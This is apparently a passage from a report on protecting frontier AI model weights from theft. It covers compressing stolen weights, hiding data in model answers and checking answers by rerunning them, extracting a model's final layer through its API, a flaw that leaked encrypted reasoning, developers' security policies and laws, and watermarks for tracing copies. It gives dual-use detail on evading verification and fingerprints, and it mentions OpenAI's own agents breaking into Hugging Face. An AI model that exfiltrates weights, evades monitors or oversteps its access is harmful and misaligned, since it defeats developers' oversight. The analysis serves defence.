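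### How far a thief can compress the weights

A thief can compress a model's weights further than an operator can. Operators who round weights to fewer bits need the compressed model to still answer quickly, but a stolen file can be unusable until someone spends time and computing power restoring it. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this makes the file, using a method that replaces groups of weights with references to a shared table of typical values. After decompression, a short round of training repairs some of the damage from compression.

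They tested it on two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared the results with AQLM, a leading compression method designed for everyday use. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | Score with the thief's method | Score with AQLM |
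|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (originally 56.5%) | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (originally 70.5%) | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 10.7 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The models' ability must have survived in the compressed file rather than coming from the repair training alone. When the researchers gave the same training to random weights, the scores stayed near chance, at 25.6% and 27.4%.

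At 1.15 bits per weight, the small model lost only 1.6 points, while the model compressed with AQLM did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about 14-fold. The larger model lost 5 points at 3 bits per weight and 22 at 1.5. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the small one, so the tests do not show whether its size or the shorter repair caused the larger losses. A determined thief would presumably run the longer repair.

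These scores do not fully support the worked example's estimate of 187.5 days. Compression to 1/32 leaves half a bit per weight, slightly below the lowest level where the researchers measured accuracy. At 0.58 bits, the small model had lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing. A thief who wanted a nearly undamaged copy might stop at 1.15 bits. If a frontier model tolerated that as well as Qwen2-1.5B did, the text-only theft would take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time.

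The researchers also suggest that large models may be easier to compress than small ones, which would put frontier models at greater risk of theft. Their main evidence is Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. By their measurements, its weights could shrink to a tenth of a bit each with very little error, which would reduce the model from 140 gigabytes to less than one, or 1/160 of its original size. But they measured only the average squared difference between the original and restored weights, and did not run full evaluations of the restored model because they lacked the computing resources.

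A low average error in the weights does not guarantee good answers, because a small share of the weights may matter far more than the rest. Theory also gives reason for doubt. If the weights were independent random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, storing them at a tenth of a bit each would leave a squared error of at least 2^(−0.2), or about 87%, of their variance, whatever the method. Real weights have some structure, so compression can do better than this limit. But most weights are close to zero, so an error that looks tiny on a chart can be nearly as large as the weights themselves. Until someone repairs such a file and tests the model, the 160-fold figure is best treated as a hypothesis. The same caution applies to the top of the 16-fold to 100-fold range that Brown and colleagues claim "with minimal trade-offs".

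An owner can try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to have less regular tables of weights, but this made them only 3–10% harder to compress, which would add at most a few weeks to the 187.5 days. They also tried changing the weights at intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief can largely undo these changes mathematically. The researchers easily recovered working weights for a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model this way proved much harder. They preferred a watermark in the weights, which helps only after the theft.

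### Checking answers by running them again

Hidden data can leave only if the intruder can alter the answers unnoticed. Rinberg and colleagues try to reduce that opportunity, which corresponds to *s* in the formula, by checking whether the model produced the outgoing answers.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving program then picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model on the same text with the same seed should produce the same tokens again. An intruder who wants to hide data in the output has to change some of those tokens, and a second run can reveal the changes.

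In practice, honest runs also differ slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points they compared, all the answers that had been identical so far continued with the same token. For Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

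Their proposed system works as follows:

1. The API server records each request and answer, with the seed and the exact versions of the model and the code.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records and runs the trusted version of the model on them.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest server was to pick it with that seed, allowing for rounding differences.
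4. The security team investigates accounts or machines whose answers deviate too much.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it. The verification server already has the complete text, so it can calculate the probabilities for every position in one pass instead of generating one token at a time. Hardware typically does this three to five times more efficiently. The server can also check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however many messages the service sends.

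The system also limits an intruder who knows exactly how it works and stays below its threshold. If the verification server would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the intruder's choice among them can convey at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Without any check, the intruder could choose from the whole vocabulary and convey about 16 bits per token. The sum of these limits over all positions caps the data an intruder can hide in an answer, whatever the hiding method.

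A second test lowered this ceiling. About 0.1% of honest tokens received the most suspicious possible score, so a strict threshold would have rejected many honest answers. But nearly all honest tokens were among the model's top choices. The researchers therefore tolerated a small number of tokens with suspicious scores if they ranked among the model's top eight, which limits each to 3 bits of information, and treated the others as dangerous.

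Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, an intruder could hide less than 0.5% of the data they could hide without the check, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

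The slowdown can't be applied directly to the 187.5 days, because it seems to be measured against an intruder who can pick every token freely, whereas Brown and colleagues already assumed that an intruder could hide only about 5 bits in a word. If the unchecked rate is 16 bits a token, 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits, or about 0.1 bits a word. That is roughly 50 times less than in the text-only example, and would lengthen the compressed theft from half a year to more than 20 years. The conversion is rough, but even a much smaller slowdown would be valuable to a developer whose models are out of date within two years.

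### Two figures that need care

Rinberg and colleagues give the rate of false alarms as less than 10⁻² (one honest token in 100) in their abstract, but as 10⁻²% (one in 10,000) in their list of contributions. In an answer of 500 tokens, a rate of one in 100 would produce at least one false alarm more than 99% of the time, while a rate of one in 10,000 would do so about 5% of the time. The paper's charts show the rate in percent, so the lower figure is probably the intended one. Even at that rate, a service with millions of answers a day could not investigate every alarm. It would have to add up the scores by account or by machine and look for patterns, and the researchers leave the choice of method to the operator.

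Their example of the time gained also seems to contain a unit error. They say that for a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 "Gb" of traffic a day, the check extends the theft from about one day to more than 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take 8 days without the check and 1,600 with it. Their numbers are correct if the unit is gigabytes, which they use elsewhere for a datacentre's daily traffic. With either unit, the check makes the theft take 200 times as long.

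### What the verification system has to be able to trust

The ceiling on hidden data holds only if several other things do:

- the verification server runs its code honestly and does not leak the weights itself;
- the log contains every message that leaves, exactly as it left, and nobody can alter it later;
- the intruder can neither predict nor influence which answers the server will check;
- every outgoing message answers an incoming request;
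- the intruder has no other channel, such as small delays in the timing of answers;
- the seeds come from a source that the intruder cannot manipulate.

The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves one more place to steal them from. But it needs to send out very little besides its verdicts, so the operator can cap its outgoing traffic far more tightly than an inference server's. It also doesn't have to be fast, so its code can be simple and easy to inspect. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it inside a trusted execution environment or almost entirely cut off from the network.

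The researchers are less clear about seeds. Their threat model allows an outside attacker to choose the seed for a request, but in their appendix they make trusted seeds a condition and warn that the guarantees weaken sharply without them. An intruder who can choose seeds can influence the answers without departing from honest behaviour, so a second run would find nothing wrong. An operator should therefore require trusted seeds, and the researchers themselves advise against letting users set them. Some APIs allow it for developers who want repeatable results.

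Keeping the seeds secret from the person who receives the answers allows a tighter limit. In the experiments, rounding left more than one possible next token at only about 2% of positions. If the intruder could choose between two tokens at each of these, a 500-token answer would carry about 10 bits, and the model in the worked example would need nearly 3 trillion answers. This limit assumes that the intruder cannot search through many possible answers for a convenient one. The researchers say a minimum answering speed would help enforce this.

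All these figures come from ordinary prompts. An intruder would look for prompts that more often give the model several plausible next tokens, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how much this would help. They also tested only the standard way of generating text. Many services speed it up by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check, and some versions of this technique would make more tokens acceptable and raise the limit on how much data could leave. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model.

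### Output probabilities that revealed a model's final layer

Egress limits and verification guard against an intruder who has taken over a server, but they do not help when a correctly working API gives its customers too much information. Brown and colleagues mention one such case, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact weights of a model's final layer from the numbers its API returned alongside its answers.

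The reason lies in the last step of the model's calculation. After processing the text, the model has a list *h* of, for example, 8,192 numbers. It multiplies them by a table of weights *W* to get a list *z* of scores, one for each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000:

*z* = *Wh*

The probabilities come from these scores. Although *z* has 100,000 entries, it is always a weighted sum of the 8,192 columns of *W*, so all possible lists of scores lie in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Someone who sees enough complete lists can count these dimensions and so learn the model's width, which companies often keep secret. The same lists also determine *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates. If *A* is any invertible 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, then *W* and *h* produce the same scores as *WA* and *A*⁻¹*h*, so no one can tell the two pairs apart from the outputs alone.

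Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the final layers of Ada and Babbage, two small OpenAI models that were already old. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they did not publish it, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack worked because customers could adjust the scores of individual tokens and see the resulting probabilities, so one remedy is not to allow both in the same request. An operator can also add noise to the probabilities or stop returning them, but either change makes it harder for customers to judge how confident the model is.

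The method works only on the final layer, because no later step hides that layer's results. Earlier layers pass their results through operations that are not simple multiplications, which breaks the argument above. With the dimensions in the example, the final layer holds about 820 million weights, less than 0.1% of a trillion-parameter model, and nobody could run the model with those weights alone. The leak mostly reveals details of the design, but it left through the model's ordinary responses, in too little traffic for any egress limit to catch.

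### The compaction flaw at OpenAI

A flaw reported in October 2026 exposed a different kind of information, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI withholds this reasoning from its API customers, partly because it is such good training material for imitation models. But a model may need its earlier reasoning later in the same conversation. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI gives the customer's software the reasoning in an encrypted block, which the software cannot read but sends back with each new request. OpenAI then does not have to store the reasoning, but customers hold encrypted copies of text that it wants to keep from them.

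In August 2026, OpenAI added protections after researchers showed that a weaker model from the same company could read a stronger model's encrypted reasoning and reveal it. Anthropic and Google had the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes how the security firm Xint then got around OpenAI's protections using compaction, a feature that shortens a long conversation into another encrypted item. The August fix stopped customers from passing reasoning directly to a different model, but it did not cover compaction, which ran on the model that had produced the reasoning. The shortened conversation could therefore contain hidden reasoning, and an older model could still read the item and reveal its contents.

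Xint demonstrated this with reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol and said that it worked at every reasoning setting tested. Xint says OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward. Xint published its findings three days after the fix. Infosecurity Magazine had no statement from OpenAI, but Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 30 September that outside researchers had found real vulnerabilities involving compaction. If OpenAI meant Xint's discovery, the flaw stayed open for more than three weeks after OpenAI publicly mentioned it.

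Xint obtained the reasoning without having to break the encryption. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the same was true of the July campaign that the company linked to Moonshot. Encryption hid the reasoning from the customer, but OpenAI's models could decrypt it, and the rules about which model could read which item had a gap. The flaw gave no access to weights, but it could have supplied material for distillation. Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it obtained.

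OpenAI has since tightened those rules. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on the company's November announcement, says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol tie their reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protections cannot read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current prompt, IT之家 reports that the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with six attacking models.

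## What developers promise, what the law requires and what can be checked

Outsiders can rarely test how well a developer protects its weights, so they depend on what the developer publishes. The main document is usually a frontier safety policy, which names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protection the developer will add once a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. The policies base the level of security on the harm a thief could do with the model, so a model that is commercially valuable but not dangerous may trigger no extra protection.

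### Which abilities trigger which protection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do. Its own plan is based on ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of protections introduced in May 2025. The security measures, which include limits on outbound data and two-person approval, are designed to keep weights from non-state attackers. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. If a model could help a well-funded team design new kinds, Anthropic promises protection that is at least as strong and covers more uses. For the industry, it recommends much stronger security for such models, roughly at SL4, the level RAND defined for defending against standard operations by leading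 state services.

Shortly before introducing ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that the standard was meant to stop. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a change that Anthropic called minor. The company argued that its main biological scenario involves many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) is more likely than theft to bring this about. It added that few employees could steal a model. That second reason is weak, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

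Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument for safety and decides for itself which arguments are good.

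Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) uses RAND's scale and adds one level, SL2+. This level builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks and a team that hunts for intruders around the clock. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures, so a model at Google's "SL3" may lack some of the measures RAND lists for SL3.

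| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry | Google DeepMind's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest means make chemical, biological or similar weapons | ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ |
| Help a well-funded team design new chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3, for more uses | Roughly SL4 | No separate level |
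| Greatly assist cyber attacks | No threshold | No threshold | SL2+ |
| Markedly speed up AI progress (for Anthropic, double it) | Experimental security projects; central records of AI development | Roughly SL4 | SL3 |
| Do the work of whole teams of AI researchers | The same | Roughly SL4 | SL4 |

Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyber attacks, but it recommends only SL2+ for such a model because it expects defenders to adapt and thinks higher security would hold back innovation too much. Its security levels are recommendations to the whole field, and Google can depart from them. It may accept weaker security if, for example, the protection matches what other developers give similar models.

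OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and a set of security controls. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. The framework contained no security standard for Critical models, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified one. The framework is organised around security practices, such as access management and independent audits, and does not use RAND's classes of attacker, so it is hard to tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

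In September 2026 Astra became the first model to reach the upper threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it met the Critical standard for cyber attacks, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

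### Security changes since August 2026

OpenAI's August measures were a response to its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so they are mostly meant to stop models from breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people and programs hold even when they don't need them. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, restricted network access and began improving its security logs. Several of these measures would also hinder a thief who took over a research server, because there would be fewer passwords on it and fewer ways to send data out.

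OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models that use tools. Small programs inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for data theft among other things. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. Half an hour is short compared with the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted for days, but it is long enough to send 2 terabytes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection. The monitoring therefore needs to be combined with a limit on outbound data.

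Anthropic finished two experimental security projects on 30 September and reported the results in October. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that checks whether its servers' answers come from a particular set of weights. The company wanted it mainly as a defence against attackers who secretly alter a model. Such a check should also leave an intruder less room to hide stolen data in answers, which was the aim of the verification system that Rinberg and colleagues designed. To build the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

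The other project tested how extreme security would affect Anthropic's work. The company built small air-gapped environments, whose networks have no connection to any other, and ran workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It largely left out the physical security that such a site would need.

### How the promises compare with RAND's levels

In these documents, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind claims to have reached SL4 or SL5. Both recommend SL4 for models more capable than those they had when they wrote the policies. Google DeepMind emphasises that the whole field would have to adopt SL4, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

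ASL-3 is hard to place on RAND's scale. It targets non-state attackers, which suggests SL3, but RAND's third class of attacker also includes insiders with real access. A company whose standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders therefore cannot claim all of SL3. Google's SL2+ does cover insiders, but Google still places it below SL3.

Timing is also a problem. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it advises the industry to have SL4 at that threshold. But its target date for broadly hardening its own systems is 1 July 2027. By then it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, which it keeps secret so as not to help attackers. In October it added physical security at its datacentres, because it is now building its own.

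The secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. It must also commission one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it, though that review may stay private. Anthropic's criteria for choosing reviewers include experience in testing models for dangerous abilities but not experience in breaking into networks. A third party also reviews the company about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its own procedures.

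Google submits its infrastructure to penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, but the framework doesn't include the results. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new SL2+ level but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. None of the three companies has published an outside assessment of whether a capable thief could steal its weights. That may change, because Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them deeper access than outside testers usually get. It also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this.

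Work towards SL5 is at the prototype stage. One of RAND's measures for that level is to keep weights that aren't in production on a completely isolated network. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". This is progress, though a server that answers customers can't be completely isolated. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its roadmap, lists a study of confidential computing for the whole life of a model among the projects considered in February, but the company chose two others. Outside the companies, the SL5 Task Force has been working on designs that would let developers reach the level within a few years.

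### Duties in the European Union, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A model normally falls into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice published in July 2025 spells out what counts as adequate. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

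A signatory to the code must define which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outside non-state groups and insiders. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level, but the final code doesn't specify one. Signatories also agree to keep a register of the devices and places that hold the model weights. The security duties end once the weights are public. They don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The requirement to cover insiders is in tension with the exclusions in Anthropic's ASL-3, although Anthropic says it handles legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents.

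California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum standard. A company that breaks a promise in its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary policy partly enforceable once it is part of the framework, but it may also tempt companies to promise less.

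New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 made a theft of weights a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's law.

| Law | Whom it binds | Duty to report stolen weights | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Signatories report to the EU's AI Office within 5 days of learning of a serious breach, including theft of weights | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
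| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training calculations; the strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers, defined much as in California | Within 72 hours, probably under the same condition | From January 2027 |

SB 53 requires a company to report the theft of a model only if it leads to death or injury, so no report is required if an intelligence service copies a model and uses it quietly for research without hurting anyone. The EU's code covers such a theft, but the report goes to the AI Office and the public may never see it. All these rules also depend on the company noticing the theft.

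### The Khanna letters and the public record

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for information that the American laws do not make them publish. Alper reports for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that he requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and an account of their defences. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, warned that stolen weights could immediately eliminate America's lead, and that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity.

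Reuters noted that developers have reported many cases of distillation but that few thefts of weights are known. The companies did not immediately respond to its questions, and none of them appears to have published a reply to Khanna since. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on 20 November. One of its five main findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but none of the five concerns stolen weights. The report has a classified annex, so the committee may know more than it has made public.

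It would be a mistake to conclude from this short record that thefts are rare. A theft becomes public only if the owner notices it and somebody then talks about it. Suppose that owners notice 30% of thefts and that 20% of those become public. Each theft then has a 6% chance of becoming known, and the chance that ten thefts would all stay hidden is

0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54%

With 50 thefts, the chance of a clean record falls to about 5%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but if they are similar to these, a clean record is good evidence that there weren't dozens of thefts, but very poor evidence that there weren't several.

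The known cases are also unrepresentative. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because someone posted the files on the internet. A spy or a competitor would keep the copy secret, since a secret copy is worth more and carries less legal risk. The owner also has reasons to keep a theft quiet, such as to avoid alarming investors and customers or spoiling an investigation. A large number of secret thefts is less likely because weights are large, few organisations have the hardware to run the biggest models, and people in several companies and agencies would have to keep the secret. These obstacles don't rule out a few thefts by capable states.

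### The dispute over what security costs

Security measures take up time and computing power that researchers would otherwise use. OpenAI says that its August changes required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. For two weeks it paused training of the models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Amelia Glaese, the vice president who oversees its safety work, told reporters that people could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. She also expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate customer work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

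OpenAI has published one figure, an estimate that the new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If that work were half of all the company's inference, the total computing power used for inference would rise by 10%. This is expensive for a large developer, but a company can budget for it. The cost of the delays is harder to estimate because a competitor may use the time to get ahead.

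People who think such measures are worth the delay can point to the same episode. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold, although some smaller experiments were still waiting. Removing unneeded privileges and vulnerable shared services is also ordinary security practice. Part of the August delay therefore came from having postponed such work, and the company might have lost less time by doing it earlier.

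A company that cannot stop a state's billion-dollar operation can still stop a criminal gang, and can force a state to spend more and take greater risks of discovery. Some argue that high security is nevertheless pointless for a single company because no company can withstand a leading state alone. RAND's 2024 report gives this some support, since it concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly found that some top-level measures for protecting training know-how might need government support and years of preparation. But they also found that meaningful improvements are possible at every level, which answers much of the argument.

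Google and Anthropic make a different argument, that strong security does little for society unless every developer adopts it. This is true of some harms, because a thief may be able to take an equally dangerous model from a less careful company. But Google's framework allows it to accept security that only matches its competitors', and if every company did this, none would have to improve first. Anthropic, however, promises to make a significant effort to catch up when a competitor introduces a clearly better protection at a similar cost, though it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

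Laws that bind every developer could remove the competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Lawmakers would have to decide how much delay a given level of protection justifies. The most useful evidence would be measurements of how much isolation slows research. Anthropic has built environments to test this, but its public roadmap contains no figures from them.

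## How a stolen copy can be identified and why private copies go unseen

The first sign that a company's model weights may have been stolen is sometimes another developer's model that seems unusually similar to its own. The company then has to work out whether the other developer copied the weights, trained a new model on the original's answers, or trained one on much of the same public text.

### What the investigator has to hold

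How firmly the owner can answer depends on what it can get from the suspect. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, distinguish three kinds of access:

- the suspect's weight files, which the owner can search for a hidden mark or compare with its own;
- the probabilities that the suspect gives to possible next tokens;
- only the suspect's answers, as any customer of an API would see them.

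An owner can run by far the strongest tests with the suspect model's files. The owner can get these if the suspect publishes the model, or perhaps if a court orders the suspect to hand them over.

Probabilities are rarer but can be very informative. As the attack on OpenAI's final layers showed, a model's scores for the next token all lie in a space fixed by its final table of weights, *W*. The owner knows its own *W* and can check whether the suspect's scores lie in the same space. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, an unrelated model's scores practically never would. Fine-tuning that alters the final layer turns an exact match into an approximate one, and few commercial APIs return complete scores. *EverTracer* (2025) describes another approach, a planted fingerprint that shows up in probabilities, and reports that it survived merging better than its rivals. (Merging means combining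 the weights of two models of the same design to get the skills of both.)

### A mark hidden in the weights

Brown and colleagues, who measured how far a thief could compress stolen weights, also tested a watermark for tracing them. It works like this:

1. The owner writes the time and the location of a particular copy, such as the datacentre or server, as a 128-bit number.
2. An error-correcting code adds check bits, so that the owner can still read the number if some bits get damaged.
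3. The owner spreads the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer, raising some weights and lowering others by a tiny amount in a secret pattern.
4. To read a bit back, the owner adds up the same weights, counting each as positive or negative according to the pattern.

The change to each weight is 6*σ*/√*R*, where *σ* is the typical spread of weights in the layer and *R* is the number of weights used. If *R* is a million, each weight changes by only 0.006*σ*, which hardly affects the model. In the sum, these changes total 6,000*σ*, while the ordinary values of the weights mostly cancel out and leave about 1,000*σ*, so the mark stands out clearly.

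To help the mark survive further training, the researchers calculated the direction in which training would push the weights and placed the mark at right angles to it. This took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered all 128 bits of the record.

The error correction has a smaller margin than this suggests. The code has 511 bits, of which 64 are check bits, and a standard code of that kind can repair seven errors, or 1.4% of its length. But a 128-bit record doesn't need the full length. With its check bits it takes up 192 bits, and seven errors are 3.6% of those. The full recovery makes sense if the researchers shortened the code to 192 bits, or if the real error rate was well below 3%.

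The test was also mild. In the same paper, repairing a heavily compressed model took at least 50 million tokens of training, about 40 times as many as the watermark was tested against. The paper reports no test of the mark after compression. Spreading the mark should help it survive compression, because rounding errors are mostly unrelated to the secret pattern and tend to cancel out. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and they tried only one layer, assuming that the others would behave similarly.

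Other watermarks have passed broader tests. *SEAL* (2025) reports that an investigator with the files can read its watermark with an average bit error rate of 0.95% after fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation and merging. *PathMark* (2026) marks mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The owner trains the router to send a secret phrase to particular experts. In marked models, those experts received an average of 95.5% of the routing probability when the phrase appeared.

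A different mark for each server would help most after a theft. One recovered copy would then narrow the search from the whole company to one machine and the period when it used those weights. The owner could compare that period with the access logs. Because marking is quick, a server could get a new mark each time it loads the model. Separate marks also work for copies given to outside recipients. Mistral said the leaked Miqu model carried a watermark, and a different one for each early-access customer would have pointed to the customer whose employee leaked it.

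If each server's copy carries a different mark, the servers no longer hold identical weights, so a verification server that reruns their answers would need the matching copy to avoid small discrepancies. The mark identifies the copy but not the person who took it, and a thief who steals the master file before the owner has marked it gets an unmarked copy. Several recipients who pool their copies may be able to obscure the marks, so the owner needs a marking code designed to resist this.

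The owner also has to convince others that the mark was there before the dispute, because someone who chooses the secret pattern afterwards can search for one that appears to reveal a message in an unrelated model. An owner can avoid suspicion of this by depositing the pattern and the expected record with a third party before using the marked copy. The chance that an unrelated file would then produce the right 128 bits is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹.

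### Secret questions and how they fail

An owner who expects to see only a suspected copy's answers can plant a fingerprint in the original model by training it to give an odd reply to a secret question. The owner later asks the suspected copy the same question. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) extends this method to an identifying code that the owner can read back from the answers, which could also distinguish one recipient's copy from another's.

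Ordinary fine-tuning has long been the main test of whether such fingerprints last, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). The table below draws on *KinGuard* (2026), *DNF* (2026) and *FPEdit* (2025), each of which proposes a new scheme. The last column comes from Nasery and colleagues, who acted as a company that runs a copied model and tries to hide the copying.

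| Fingerprint | After fine-tuning or rounding | After merging with another model | Secret questions that failed against a hostile host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain&Hash | Fine-tuning erased it (*KinGuard*, *DNF*) | Largely gone at about half and half (*DNF*) | 100% |
| Instructional Fingerprint | 100% left (*DNF*); unreliable (*KinGuard*) | Fairly robust (*DNF*); quickly lost (*KinGuard*) | 100% |
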